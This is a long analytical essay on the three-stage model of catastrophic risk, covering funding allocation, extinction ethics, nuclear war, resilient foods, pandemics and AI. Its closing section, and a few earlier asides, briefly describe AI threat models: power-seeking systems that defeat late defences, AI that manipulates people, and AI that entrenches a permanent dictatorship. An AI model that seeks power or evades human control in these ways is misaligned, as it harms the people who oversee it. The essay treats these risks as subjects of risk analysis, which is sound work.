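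Cox (2012), in *Evaluating and Improving Risk Formulas for Allocating Limited Budgets to Expensive Risk‐Reduction*, used simple simulations to compare the best use of a budget with rankings based on common formulas, such as probability times impact. He chose conditions that favoured the formulas, in which the components of each risk were independent and no measure affected the value of another. For a given cost, the rankings still sometimes achieved as little as 60% of the best possible risk reduction. Ranking measures by risk reduction per unit of cost achieved 98% to 100%, except with very small budgets that covered only a few risks.

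Even that better ranking can fail when measures interact. Cox (2009), in *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?*, argued that priority lists do not give the greatest benefit when the effects of different measures are uncertain and correlated, as they often are in practice. Suppose that a famine carries a 1% risk of extinction and that a government can afford two of three equally priced emergency foods, any of which will save humanity if it works. Two of them depend on the same untested bacterium, so there is a 60% chance that both will work and a 40% chance that neither will. The third has an independent 50% chance of working. A ranking puts the two bacterial foods first, but buying both leaves a 0.4% risk of extinction, while buying one of them and the third leaves a 0.2% risk.

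A list can also fail because the best set of measures for a larger budget may leave out the best measure for a smaller one. Suppose that half of all laboratory accidents are leaks and half are infections among staff. Training would prevent 60% of each kind, new filters every leak, and a vaccine every infection. If the three cost the same, a laboratory that can afford only one should choose training. A laboratory that can afford two should buy the filters and the vaccine, which together would prevent all the accidents, whereas training and either of the others would prevent only 80%.

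Cox recommends choosing the whole portfolio at once. This matters most for measures against the same danger, like the foods and the laboratory precautions. For measures against separate small risks, the expected total reduction is close to the sum of the individual expected reductions, whether or not they are correlated, so ranking measures by reduction per dollar will usually come close to the best portfolio. Correlation could still matter to a funder who wanted to avoid having every project fail together. A computer could check all 1,024 possible combinations of ten candidate projects, but someone would first have to estimate how each project changes the effects of the others.

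## Extinction, deaths and the value of the future as different aims

Halving any of the three stage probabilities halves p, but these changes are equally valuable only if preventing extinction is the sole aim. Most people also want to prevent disasters that kill millions or billions but leave survivors. In the running example, a thousand possible centuries contain 20 global catastrophes, 10 of which end in extinction. Suppose that extinction kills 8 billion people and a lesser global catastrophe kills 1 billion. The total is then 10 × 8 + 10 × 1 = 90 billion deaths, an average of 90 million per century.

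Halving c or g leaves 10 global catastrophes, 5 of which kill everyone, and the average death toll falls to 45 million. Halving e leaves all 20 global catastrophes, but only 5 kill everyone, so the average is 55 million. The averages differ because success in the endgame reduces a catastrophe's death toll from 8 billion to 1 billion, whereas success at an earlier stage prevents the remaining 1 billion deaths too.

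Prevention also stops catastrophes that would never have become global. The last column of the table includes these, on the assumption that each kills 20 million people.

| Change | p | Expected deaths in global catastrophes | Expected deaths in all catastrophes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 90 million | 93.6 million |
| Halve c | 0.5% | 45 million | 46.8 million |
| Halve g | 0.5% | 45 million | 48.8 million |
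| Halve e | 0.5% | 55 million | 58.6 million |

Reducing e prevents a much smaller share of expected deaths when few global catastrophes lead to extinction. The superforecasters' medians for nuclear weapons implied an e of 1.9%. With the same death tolls for global catastrophes, halving e would prevent only about 6% of the expected deaths from these catastrophes, while halving c or g would prevent half.

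These figures are based on the assumption that resilience saves lives only by preventing extinction, which probably understates its benefits. A food reserve that could keep the species alive would also feed people in lesser catastrophes. If the reserve halved e in the running example and also cut the death toll of a lesser global catastrophe to 500 million, expected deaths in global catastrophes would fall to 47.5 million, almost as low as after halving c or g.

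Counting deaths also leaves out everyone who would have been born later. *High risk, low reward*, a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad, recalls Derek Parfit's comparison between a war that kills 99% of humanity and one that kills everybody. Parfit thought the second many times worse, because it would also prevent all future lives. If extinction is X times as bad as a lesser global catastrophe, halving e removes this share of the expected harm from global catastrophes:

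e(X − 1) / (2 + 2e(X − 1)).

With e at 50%, the share is 39% when X is 8 and 49% when X is 100. With e at 1.9%, it is 33% when X is 100 and 47% when X is 1,000. Treating p as the only aim is therefore a good approximation for someone who thinks extinction is thousands of times worse than other global catastrophes. Not every ethical theory supports that weighting. Greaves points out that it is unclear how bad extinction is on "person-affecting" views (roughly, views on which an outcome's value depends on how it affects particular people).

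### Whether prevention deserves more money

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum raised this problem with Cotton-Barratt. The commenter accepted that equal proportional cuts have equal effects on extinction, but doubted that extinction was the right measure. They preferred estimating the value of saving lives at every level of severity. In their model, saving a life is worth more in a severe catastrophe than in normal times, but severe catastrophes are so much rarer that the expected value of saving lives in them is still lower. They concluded that prevention should probably get more money than response, and response more than resilience.

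Cotton-Barratt agreed that society should spend relatively more on response, and especially prevention, than the 2020 paper alone would suggest. The paper was explicitly about extinction, he said, while response and prevention also protect other things that people value. But he thought it strangely indirect to model extinction risk through changes in population size without analysing extinction itself.

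The commenter replied that they wanted to capture the overall effect of saving lives, and that anyone who thinks extinction especially important can raise the model's elasticity parameter. This sets how quickly the value of a life rises as the surviving population shrinks. If a tenth of humanity survives, an elasticity of 1 makes each life saved worth ten times as much as usual, and an elasticity of 2 makes it worth a hundred times as much.

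That answers only part of Cotton-Barratt's objection. Two disasters might each leave a million survivors but carry very different chances of extinction if only one has ruined the soil. A model based only on the number of survivors would give both the same chance.

In the running example, halving e prevents 35 million expected deaths in global catastrophes and halving c prevents 45 million. Resilience is therefore still the better choice if halving e costs less than about 78% of what halving c costs.

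### Survival in a damaged world

Greaves leans towards defining an existential catastrophe as an event that removes a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future, so that the term includes outcomes such as a permanent worldwide tyranny. She suggests that "large" might mean 90%, though 50% would also be reasonable. On this definition, e is the probability that a global catastrophe leads to a loss at least that large.

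Passing the endgame then no longer means losing everything. In one of Greaves's examples, a dictatorship takes over the world and has about a 1% chance of ever being overthrown. She counts the takeover as an existential catastrophe because the expected value of the future has collapsed, even though a good future is still possible. If the chance of overthrow were 30%, and the dictatorship would otherwise destroy all value, the expected loss would be 70%. The takeover would still count as an existential catastrophe under a 50% threshold, but an analyst who treated every such event as a total loss would overstate the expected loss.

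In another example, the population hopes to overthrow a dictatorship, not knowing that AI has already made it permanent. Greaves would prefer to say that the catastrophe happened at the takeover and that the later discovery is only evidence of it. If so, measures to lower e must take effect before the takeover becomes permanent, which may be long before anyone knows it is permanent.

A threshold also hides smaller permanent losses. Suppose that survivors of a global catastrophe always rebuild, but that their future is worth only 60% of what it would have been. This loss of 40% doesn't count towards e under either of Greaves's thresholds. If s is the value of the future after survival, as a share of its value without the catastrophe, the expected loss is

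c·g·(1 − (1 − e)·s).

When s is 1, this reduces to c·g·e. When s is 0.6, the expected loss in the running example is 1.4% of the value of the future, and two-sevenths of that loss comes from centuries in which humanity survives. Halving c or g cuts the loss to 0.7%, but halving e cuts it only to 1.1%, because success at the last stage preserves a damaged future rather than the whole one.

Nobody knows what s is or how likely survivors are to recover. If a disaster taught people to govern themselves better, s could even exceed 1, and late successes would then be worth more than early ones.

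### Improving the future by other routes

Someone who cares about the value of the future may also want to support measures that don't affect any of the three stages. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed *Maxipok*, a rule of thumb that altruists should maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) object that following this rule can make the future worse.

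In their main example, small terrorist groups have weapons that could kill everyone. A strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction from these weapons this century from 1% to zero. But it would also entrench authoritarian control and reduce cultural and moral diversity, making civilisation 5% less valuable at all future times. MacAskill and Assadi divide the effect of any action into two parts:

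(P₁ − P₀)·K₀ + P₁·(K₁ − K₀).

P is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it. The subscript 0 means without the action and 1 means with it. If K₀ is 1, the world government's effect is 0.01 × 1 + 1 × (−0.05) = −0.04. Only the gain of 0.01 counts under maxipok, so the rule favours the government, although it would be worth having only if it removed a risk of more than 5%.

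Maxipok would be a safe rule if nearly every possible future were either almost worthless or close to the best possible. MacAskill and Assadi consider three reasons to believe this:

- Any reasonably good civilisation might gradually improve until it was nearly ideal. They reply that an immortal dictator might know what was right and not care.
- Value might have a ceiling that many futures would reach. They reply that badness seems to have no matching floor, so futures could still differ enormously.
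- The best uses of resources might be so much better than all others that nothing else matters. They are undecided about this, but reply that different groups might divide up space and use their shares differently, which would leave the total anywhere in between.

MacAskill and Assadi reject another defence of Maxipok, that the effects of everything short of extinction fade with time. They argue that advanced AI could enforce a constitution indefinitely by copying itself and checking the copies against backups. They think it is at least as likely as extinction that some values or institutions will become permanent this century. They therefore want altruists to work on any "grand challenge", meaning an event where people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. Halving the probability at any stage of the running example would meet that standard, and so might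 a small improvement to a permanent constitution.

The world government example proves that lowering p isn't always an improvement, but its numbers are invented, so it can't show how often the two aims conflict. Bostrom offered Maxipok only as a rule of thumb. Rival governments might also find it easier to agree on avoiding extinction than on which institutions should be permanent. Probably no one could estimate a 5% change in the value of all future civilisation with much confidence.

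### Comparisons with other causes

A funder has to convert proportional reductions in risk back into absolute ones before comparing a danger with another cause. Halving a one-in-ten risk removes five percentage points, which is 100,000 times more than halving a one-in-a-million risk removes.

Suppose halving either risk would cost $1 billion, and count only the 8 billion people alive today. Halving the larger risk would save 400 million expected lives at $2.50 each, while halving the smaller would save 4,000 at $250,000 each. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) cites an estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell that $5,000 spent on bed nets could save a life from malaria. At that price, $1 billion would save 200,000 people.

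Counting future generations could reverse this result. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, a billion people live on Earth at any one time for the next billion years, for a total of 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. Even halving a one-in-a-million risk of losing them all would save five billion lives in expectation. Thorstad thinks such calculations greatly overstate what people today can achieve.

### Thorstad's argument from later risks

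Bostrom's calculation requires an absolute reduction in *cumulative risk*, the chance of extinction at any point in the billion years. Thorstad argues that people today mainly influence *period risk*, the risk in their own century or those soon after. If every century has the same risk r, the chance of surviving N centuries is (1 − r)ᴺ. For humanity to have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting ten million centuries, r must be below about two in a million. Thorstad notes that many people who worry about existential risk put it at 15% to 20% this century. A seemingly tiny reduction in cumulative risk may therefore require the risk in every century to be about 100,000 times lower than these estimates.

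*High risk, low reward* works through a simple model in which each century has the same value, v, and the same risk, r. If humanity survives the present century, it can expect 1/r centuries in total, including this one. That is 5 centuries if r is 20% and 50 if r is 2%. Halving only this century's risk then has the following value:

- from 20% to 10%: 0.10 × 5v = 0.5v;
- from 2% to 1%: 0.01 × 50v = 0.5v.

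This is consistent with the point that halving a large risk is worth more. Thorstad compares two worlds with different levels of total risk, and the safer one has a longer future to protect. A funder usually compares two dangers in the same world. The future after this century is then the same in both cases, so halving the larger danger is worth more in proportion to its size.

The model still matters for comparisons with other causes, because later dangers reduce the value of surviving this one. Thorstad applied this point to Millett and Snyder-Beattie's work on biological weapons. They considered a $250 billion programme that lowers the risk by 1% of its starting value, and assumed that humanity would otherwise last a million years. With their power-law estimate of the risk from terrorism, the programme costs about $18 per year of life saved. Thorstad instead assumed a 20% risk per century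 from all causes and counted only the reduction in this century's risk. The expected future then shrinks from 10,000 centuries to 5, and the cost rises to about $35,000 per year of life saved, compared with his benchmark of about $100 for the best global health charities.

### Replies about lasting safety

*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, rejects the assumption of constant risk. A constant risk of 0.1% a year, the figure in the Stern Review on climate change, would imply a 99.3% chance of extinction within 5,000 years, which the reply considers implausibly high. Some dangers, such as nuclear war, last as long as people are exposed to them. The arrival of superintelligent AI may be a one-time danger, and if humanity survives it, a benevolent AI might remove other dangers too. The reply puts the chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival at 5% or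 10%.

Even a 5% chance of a long, secure future greatly reduces the programme's cost per year of life. Suppose that surviving this century brings a 5% chance of a secure million years, and otherwise the five centuries in Thorstad's calculation. The average is then about 505 centuries, and the cost falls from $35,000 to about $350 per year of life. If the secure future lasts a billion years, the cost is about 36 cents.

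Thorstad calls the idea that risk is high now but will soon become very low the *time of perils* hypothesis, and considers it poorly supported. The later risk also has to be extremely low. If it settled at 0.1% per century, humanity could expect to last only about a thousand more centuries, and with a 5% chance of reaching that level, the programme would cost more than $3,000 per year of life. When a reader asked why the chance of lasting safety should be 5% and not 0.5% or 50%, the reply was that the figure was a subjective judgement. The case for the programme therefore depends heavily on a number that nobody knows how to estimate well.

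### How many people there will be

Thorstad also objects that forecasts of enormous populations are based on how many people the Earth or the galaxy could support, not on how many children people will want. He cites a projection in which fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman and only 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born.

Mathers (2025), in *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms*, asked for replies to Thorstad's arguments. Ryan Greenblatt answered that low fertility won't last, because groups that have more children will become a larger share of the population, and that some people want to create vast numbers of digital minds. Thorstad had anticipated the fertility point, noting that birth rates are falling even in the groups where they are highest and that children often don't adopt their parents' views on family size. Mathers added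 that Thorstad had probably looked less hard for mistakes that lead people to underestimate the future population.

This dispute also affects which stage to target. If the low projection is right, a catastrophe that kills an eighth of humanity may also prevent about an eighth of future births, because a population shrinking by choice has no reason to grow back. Extinction would then be eight times as bad as that catastrophe, just as it is when counting deaths, and halving e would again do only 78% as much good as halving c or g. If the population instead grew back to a very high level and stayed there for millions of years, the lesser catastrophe would do little harm compared with extinction, and halving c, g or e would do almost the same amount of good.

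## What the model has contributed to work on nuclear war, pandemics and AI

### Nuclear war before and after the first strike

Foundations spend little on nuclear risk, and most of that goes to preventing the first use of a weapon. Christian Ruhl, who studied the field for the philanthropic adviser Founders Pledge, told the careers charity 80,000 Hours that nuclear work could expect about $32 million a year after its largest funder, the MacArthur Foundation, withdrew.

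Ruhl calls measures that act before the first nuclear strike "left of boom" and measures that act after it "right of boom". Disarmament and non-proliferation are left of boom. Right-of-boom measures include ways to stop a limited war from escalating or to end it, shelters, and food for survivors. If the catastrophe starts with the first strike, all left-of-boom measures count as prevention in the three-stage model, while right-of-boom measures include both response and resilience.

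For Founders Pledge's *Philanthropy to the right of boom*, Ruhl searched a database of grants on nuclear issues and counted those that might help after a first strike. These grants received at most one-thirtieth of the money. He included doubtful cases, so the true share is probably lower. James Acton, who co-directs the nuclear programme at the Carnegie Endowment, said he would be surprised if it was as high as one-thirtieth.

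The grants that Ruhl classified as definitely right of boom date from 2017 to 2022 and total about $13.5 million. Little of that money went to stopping escalation.

| Purpose | Total |
|---|---|
| Research on the effects of nuclear war, mainly on the climate | $8.0 million |
| Food production after a catastrophe | $4.5 million |
| Controlling escalation, and rules for nuclear command systems | $1.0 million |

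A commenter on the forum version of *Philanthropy to the right of boom* suggested replacing left and right with prevention, response and resilience. He thought that much of the research on the effects of nuclear war was really meant to help prevent one, and that response and resilience might each receive a hundredth as much as prevention. Ruhl preferred his own division because stopping escalation after a limited strike also "prevents" the largest wars. They disagree only about where the catastrophe starts. Controlling escalation counts as response if it starts with the first strike, but as prevention if it starts with all-out war.

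### How much of Ruhl's case depends on the model

Ruhl draws on the three-stage model in *Christian Ruhl on why we're entering a new nuclear age*, a summary of his podcast interview, where he cites the 2020 paper by Cotton-Barratt and colleagues to support having several layers of defence. He compares the present situation to driving cars without seatbelts or airbags. But his written report does not cite the paper, and its argument does not depend on it. In the report, Ruhl starts from the premises that the largest wars matter most and that nobody knows which measures are effective. He concludes that donors should look for neglected measures and combine approaches that would fail in different circumstances, a strategy he calls robust diversification.

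To illustrate the first premise, he supposes that a terrorist bomb would kill 100,000 people and an all-out war would kill a billion. Preventing the war would then be worth 10,000 times as much as preventing the bomb, all else equal. He adds that almost all the harm from nuclear war comes well after the first strike.

A limited nuclear war has to start before it can escalate, so halving the chance that one starts prevents as many all-out wars of this kind as halving the chance of escalation, and it also prevents limited wars. The enormous harm from the largest wars is therefore not a reason to act after the first strike. It is more useful for choosing among preventive measures, and favors, for instance, working on relations between the United States and Russia before working on nuclear terrorism.

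A commenter on the interview thought Ruhl overstated even the importance of large wars, because they are much rarer than small ones. In conventional wars, the probability density of a death toll is roughly proportional to the toll raised to the power of −2.6. Multiplying by the number of deaths changes the exponent to −1.6, so the commenter calculated that wars a thousand times as deadly deserve only 0.00158% as much spending.

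This figure comes from comparing bands of equal width, such as wars that kill between 1 million and 1.1 million people with wars that kill between 1 billion and 1.0001 billion. A more natural comparison is between wars that kill one to two million and wars that kill one to two billion. Expected deaths then fall only as the power of 0.6, which makes the figure 1.6%, a thousand times higher. The commenter also accepted that nuclear wars may grow much faster than conventional ones, which would raise the figure further.

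Neglect is the stronger part of Ruhl's case. If returns are logarithmic and two stages are equally tractable, a dollar does thirty times as much good at a stage that has received a thirtieth of the money. But Ruhl's ratio covers only philanthropy. Some American agencies also plan for what happens after deterrence fails, including Strategic Command, which is responsible for the country's nuclear forces. Ruhl could not find out how much they spend, and secrecy may make it impossible to know. He and Acton see the government's interest as another reason to fund such work, because a policy is easier to influence when officials are already thinking about it.

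Nobody has good estimates of the probability of each stage. Ruhl (2023), in *Global Catastrophic Nuclear Risk*, a guide for donors, combines published estimates into a chance of nuclear war of about 1% a year. He warns that such figures group together different kinds of war and can't be used to tell how likely each kind is to escalate. An analyst using p = c·g·e would have a rough value for c, the chance that a war starts, but almost no information about g, the chance that it escalates.

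### Whether preparing for nuclear war makes it more likely

Many specialists dislike work on the later stages because they think it could weaken the restraint that has prevented nuclear war so far. They worry that research on limiting a war might make it look winnable, and that shelters might make it look survivable. Acton adds that people on both the left and the right have political reasons to avoid the work. People on the left fear that admitting a nuclear war could be controlled would help to justify new low-yield weapons, while people on the right don't want to look like Dr. Strangelove.

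There is some evidence for the worry that lowering g or e in the three-stage model will raise c. Founders Pledge cites research by Fiona Cunningham and Taylor Fravel on Chinese strategists, who believe that nobody could control escalation after even a limited use of nuclear weapons. According to Cunningham and Fravel, this belief restrains China's leaders from pursuing limited use. Persuading those leaders that escalation is manageable might weaken that restraint.

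Ruhl replies that wars can start by accident, whatever leaders believe about surviving them. He adds that civil defence makes an attacker less sure of what its weapons will achieve, which could discourage an attack. He still calls the concern valid and wants more research on it.

Because the model multiplies the probabilities of its stages, a programme that halved the chance of a first strike escalating to all-out war would make all-out war more likely only if it also more than doubled the chance of a first strike. If half the chance of a first strike came from accidents, which the programme doesn't affect, the chance of a deliberate strike would have to more than triple. But if the programme lowered the chance of escalation by only a tenth, a 22% rise in the chance of a deliberate strike would, in the same case, cancel the benefit. So the objection is much more serious for weak measures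 than for strong ones. Anyone who also cares about limited nuclear wars, which could kill millions, should accept only a much smaller rise in the chance of a first strike.

The danger also depends on the measure. A hotline that keeps working during a war seems unlikely to tempt anyone to start a war. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their direct link in 1963. In 80,000 Hours' *Rebuilding after apocalypse* (2025), a collection of earlier interviews, Ruhl quotes a 1990s assessment that found the link was not designed to work in a war. He concedes that the present system may be better than public sources suggest. Leaders may also not answer. Chinese leaders did not respond to repeated American attempts to reach them in 2001, after a collision forced an American spy plane to land on Hainan Island.

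Shelters have protected people better than their reputation suggests. Ruhl reports that about 400 people close to the explosion in Nagasaki survived because they were in hillside caves, and that only those near the entrances were injured. This shows that shelters can save lives when a single bomb explodes, but it is much weaker evidence that they would do so in a war that ruins harvests for years.

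### Where money has moved

Founders Pledge has funded some of what Ruhl recommended. Its *Global Catastrophic Risks Fund* lists a grant of about $2.5 million for a Carnegie Endowment project called Averting Armageddon. The fund's managers recommended the grant to outside donors in January 2024. According to Founders Pledge's *High-Impact Grantees Funded by Our Community*, the project will spend three years on ways to stop a limited nuclear exchange from escalating until it destroys civilisation.

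In 2025 the fund gave $400,000 for research on how to end a nuclear war. Founders Pledge's *2025 Impact Report* (2025) says that its staff developed the proposal with Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control expert, based on Ruhl's research. The grant was about a quarter of the fund's spending that year, whereas Ruhl found that such work received a thirtieth or less of spending across the field. More than half of the fund's spending went to unofficial diplomatic talks.

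This is the clearest case of a funder acting on reasoning like that of the three-stage model. But the report justifies the grant by how little money goes to planning for the failure of deterrence, and it doesn't estimate stage probabilities. The same funder also cites neglect as a reason to support work at the earliest stage, where individual measures can be neglected even though the stage receives most of the money. Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Risks Program* estimates that unofficial diplomacy involving the United States receives only $1 million to $4 million a year from philanthropists.

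A larger group of funders has taken a mixed approach. Axios' *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks* (2025) reported the launch of a consortium that includes Founders Pledge and the Carnegie Corporation, with $10.2 million to distribute over two years. The consortium's first round awarded $5.44 million to 12 projects. The awards listed by the Carnegie Corporation of New York include $680,000 to the Atlantic Council for work on deterrence and managing escalation, which covers the periods before and after a first strike.

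Governments were working on the later stages long before 2020, so their spending on those stages is not a sign of the model's influence. In the mid-1960s, the American official in charge of civil defence wanted to treat it as a form of arms control. He proposed exchanging technical advice with the Soviet Union on how to protect civilians, which might have kept civil defence from looking like preparation to win a war.

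### Food without sunlight

Smoke from an all-out nuclear war could block the sun for five to ten years, while the world stores only about half a year's food. Storing enough for everyone would be very expensive, and buying it quickly would leave more people hungry today. David Denkenberger and his colleagues instead study foods that need little or no sunlight, such as mushrooms, sugar made from plant fibre, protein from bacteria that consume methane, and seaweed, which can grow in cold water and dim light.

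In *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes*, Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2022) compared the cost-effectiveness of planning and research on resilient foods with that of work on AI safety. They gave each input a range, and a computer drew values from the ranges up to 32,000 times, calculating the result each time. One version of the model used Denkenberger's ranges and a survey of researchers. The other used ranges chosen by Sandberg, who had also co-written the 2020 paper on the three stages. The table shows the 5th to 95th percentile range for each of the main nuclear war inputs.

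| Input | Survey version | Sandberg's version |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of a full-scale war between the United States and Russia | 0.006% to 2% | 0.02% to 1.5% |
| Share of humanity's future potential lost in such a war | 1% to 90% | 5% to 10% |
| Share of that loss the work would prevent | 3% to 90% | 10% to 50% |
| Years for which the work stays useful | 5 to 50 | 30 to 150 |
| Cost | $26 million to $190 million | $10 million to $100 million |
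| Effectiveness lost because preparation encourages risk-taking | 1% to 10% | 0.1% to 1% |

A simplified calculation shows how the inputs combine. Take a 0.3% yearly chance of war, 60 years of usefulness, a 7% loss of future potential and a 20% reduction in that loss, all within Sandberg's ranges. The work then preserves about

0.003 × 60 × 0.07 × 0.2 = 0.0025,

or 0.25% of humanity's potential. The first two numbers play the part of c·g, because they give the chance of a global catastrophe. The third replaces e with the average loss, which also counts survival in a damaged world. The foods act only on this last stage.

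For the survey version, the published abstract of *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* gives about 98% confidence that resilient foods are better value than AI safety for money spent now, and 84% for the hundred-millionth dollar. An earlier draft gave 99% and 95% for Sandberg's version. These percentages are the share of simulated cases in which resilient foods were better value, so they assume that the model and its ranges are right. Denkenberger and colleagues acknowledge that uncertainty about the model itself greatly reduces their overall confidence.

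The estimates are very uncertain. One range, a loss of between 1% and 90% of humanity's potential, includes almost every opinion on the subject. The survey came from the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a nonprofit that Denkenberger co-founded to work on such foods, though two of the four authors had also published on AI safety. The comparison predates ChatGPT, and both the danger from AI and spending to reduce it have grown since.

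*Speedrun*, an independent quick assessment of pilot projects to scale up these foods, was far less favourable. It put the cost of lowering existential risk by 0.01 percentage points at about $260 million, with a 70% confidence interval from $2.2 million to $2.7 billion. In the simplified calculation above, a cost of $40 million implies about $1.6 million for each 0.01% of humanity's potential. The two figures measure slightly different things, but that alone can't explain a gap of more than a hundredfold.

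The allowance for risk-taking also looks small. If the foods prevent 20% of the loss from a war, losing a tenth of that effectiveness is equivalent to making war 2.5% more likely. War would have to become 25% more likely to cancel the benefit. Someone who thinks preparation seriously weakens restraint would therefore reject the model's range, and the paper has no evidence that would settle the disagreement.

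Two other doubts concern what would happen without the research. Founders Pledge notes that scientists still dispute whether a nuclear war would cool the climate severely. If it wouldn't, the foods would lose most of their value in a nuclear war, though they could still help after a large volcanic eruption or an asteroid impact. People would also adapt. In an interview that 80,000 Hours reprinted, Rob Wiblin argued that high food prices would draw workers and money into producing more. The climate writer Mark Lynas replied that smart people are seldom in charge. He had already warned that exporting countries would ban exports and that millions of hungry people would move in search of food.

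A commenter on Ruhl's report argued that past spending may make response and resilience look more neglected than they will turn out to be, because they can still be funded after a catastrophe begins, when it is too late for prevention. This objection has some merit for food, since survivors would have several months of stocks to live on while they started producing more, but much less for controlling escalation, where leaders may have only hours.

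Denkenberger, Pearce and colleagues assessed alternate foods in *Cost-Effectiveness of Interventions for Alternate Food to Address Agricultural Catastrophes Globally* (2016), four years before the three-stage model appeared, so this work did not come out of the model. They considered a 10% loss of agriculture, which they thought could kill about 500 million people.

Funding has recently moved away from the field. In 2025 ALLFED appealed for $800,000 and warned that it might have to halve its budget because its main funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, had shifted its priorities towards AI safety. The fund was choosing between risks, and the size of each risk is relevant to that choice.

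### Pandemics

Cotton-Barratt's example of an engineered pandemic is based on the three-stage model. In the example, people have worked to restrict access to pathogens but neglected ways to slow an outbreak. He introduced it directly after the halving argument in the interview with Koehler and colleagues, and presented it as hypothetical, not as a finding about actual budgets.

The case for preparing for the worst pandemics usually takes a different form. Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Biological Risks* says that governments and traditional philanthropists spend billions on health security but disproportionately neglect the most dangerous threats. It advises donors to prepare for scenarios in which the usual measures have already failed. This is the same argument Ruhl makes about nuclear war, and here it rests on severity and neglect. According to Founders Pledge, philanthropic spending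 on catastrophic biological risks is still only in the tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

People have proposed many ways to intervene at the later stages. Ruhl suggests sending high-quality respirators to every household in advance. Andy Weber, a former American defence official, told 80,000 Hours that $20 billion a year from the defence and health departments could solve the problem of catastrophic pandemics within about a decade. He considered this a small sum compared with a defence budget of $750 billion. Wiblin saw a political obstacle, since voters will think the money is being wasted if there hasn't been a pandemic lately.

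Forecasters have estimated how much some first-stage safeguards would reduce risk. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts and 22 skilled forecasters for *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025). The median expert gave a 0.3% yearly chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI models could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. With mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders and strong protections on the AI models, the estimate fell to 0.4%.

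Lowering the risk from 1.5% to 0.4% cuts it by about 73%. If the origin stage begins at 100,000 deaths, both safeguards act on c. Respirators, early detection and faster vaccines would have to lower g by 73% to reduce extinction risk as much. Halving g would still be worthwhile, since the two programmes together would leave about 13% of the original risk.

However, the risk of extinction might fall by less than 73% if the safeguards mainly stopped smaller epidemics. The forecasts are also expert judgements about conditions that nobody has observed.

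### AI and the debate about resilience

Most work on catastrophic AI risk focuses on the AI models themselves. Chin notes that leading AI companies' safety frameworks generally involve testing whether a model has dangerous abilities, and that risk management at later stages is less mature. Philanthropists often fund work on the same early stage. In June 2026 Founders Pledge made two grants, totaling $500,000, to help the European Union's AI Office evaluate whether models can manipulate people.

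*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) was an early proposal to intervene at later stages. It argues that controlling who builds or obtains a dangerous AI system becomes harder as the number of developers grows, and that strict controls also block beneficial uses. It therefore recommends reducing the harm that a given AI capability does after it has spread, through measures that avoid harmful uses, defend against those that occur, and remedy the damage.

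Avoidance, defence and remedy resemble prevention, response and resilience but divide the chain at different points. Suppose criminals use AI to attack a hospital's computers. Laws that deter the criminals are avoidance, secure software is defence, and restoring records from backups is remedy. All of this happens long before a global catastrophe, so even the remedy would not count as resilience in the three-stage model. Bernardi and colleagues also cover harms such as election manipulation, which may never threaten human survival.

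Chin later described the chain in more detail, mapping six kinds of catastrophic AI risk as paths from a hazard, through an event, to its consequences. For biological weapons, the hazard is an AI model with the relevant abilities, the event is the release of a pathogen, and the consequence is mass injury and death. He wants the maps to help people choose safeguards at each step. They contain no probabilities, so they show where someone could intervene but not where intervening would do the most good.

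Sienicki and Sienicki take a similar approach and are stricter about evidence. In their main example, a hazard has real-world effects, the effects spread, attempts to intervene fail, a civilisation-scale catastrophe follows, and people fail to preserve or restore what they need. Each step requires its own evidence, so showing that an AI system can cause serious damage doesn't show that people would be unable to stop it. Blocking one step reduces the risk from that path, but other paths may remain.

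They also reject any universal formula that multiplies scores for an AI system's capability, autonomy, access and other properties. Such a formula would give a low score to the danger from a system with little autonomy, even though people can do great harm with one. This criticism does not apply to p = c·g·e, which multiplies the conditional probabilities of events. But it does support using a separate product for each path, since misuse, accidents and a system that seeks power may need quite different safeguards.

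Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but they think its effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change. If they are right, society will often have time to notice a new danger and adapt before it becomes a catastrophe, which makes work on the later defences more promising. Neglect alone would not make this work promising, because a neglected defence may also be ineffective.

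The opposing view is that late defences fail against a capable adversary, such as the hostile AI in Cotton-Barratt's cartoon, so effort belongs at the earlier stages. Time also matters. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a gap between what AI systems can do and what people can control, which widens whenever AI capabilities grow faster than human control. They add that a widening gap doesn't prove that control has failed, since existing safeguards may have margin to spare.

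Much of the disagreement is about which kind of danger makes up most of the risk. Suppose that AI carries a 1% risk of extinction, with 0.8 percentage points from systems that would actively defeat late defences and 0.2 from misuse and accidents. A resilience programme that halves the risk from misuse and accidents but cuts the risk from such systems by only 2% lowers the total by 0.116 points. An early programme that only cuts the risk from such systems, by 15%, lowers the total by almost the same amount, 0.12 points. If the shares were reversed, the resilience programme would lower the total by about 0.4 points and the early one by only 0.03.

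Some measures would appeal to both camps. Securing power grids, banks and laboratories against attack makes society more resilient in the everyday sense and could also keep a hostile AI system from acquiring resources. The three-stage model classes this as prevention or response, because it works before the catastrophe becomes global. Someone who expects every defence to fail in the endgame could still support it, if the work is finished before the dangerous systems arrive.
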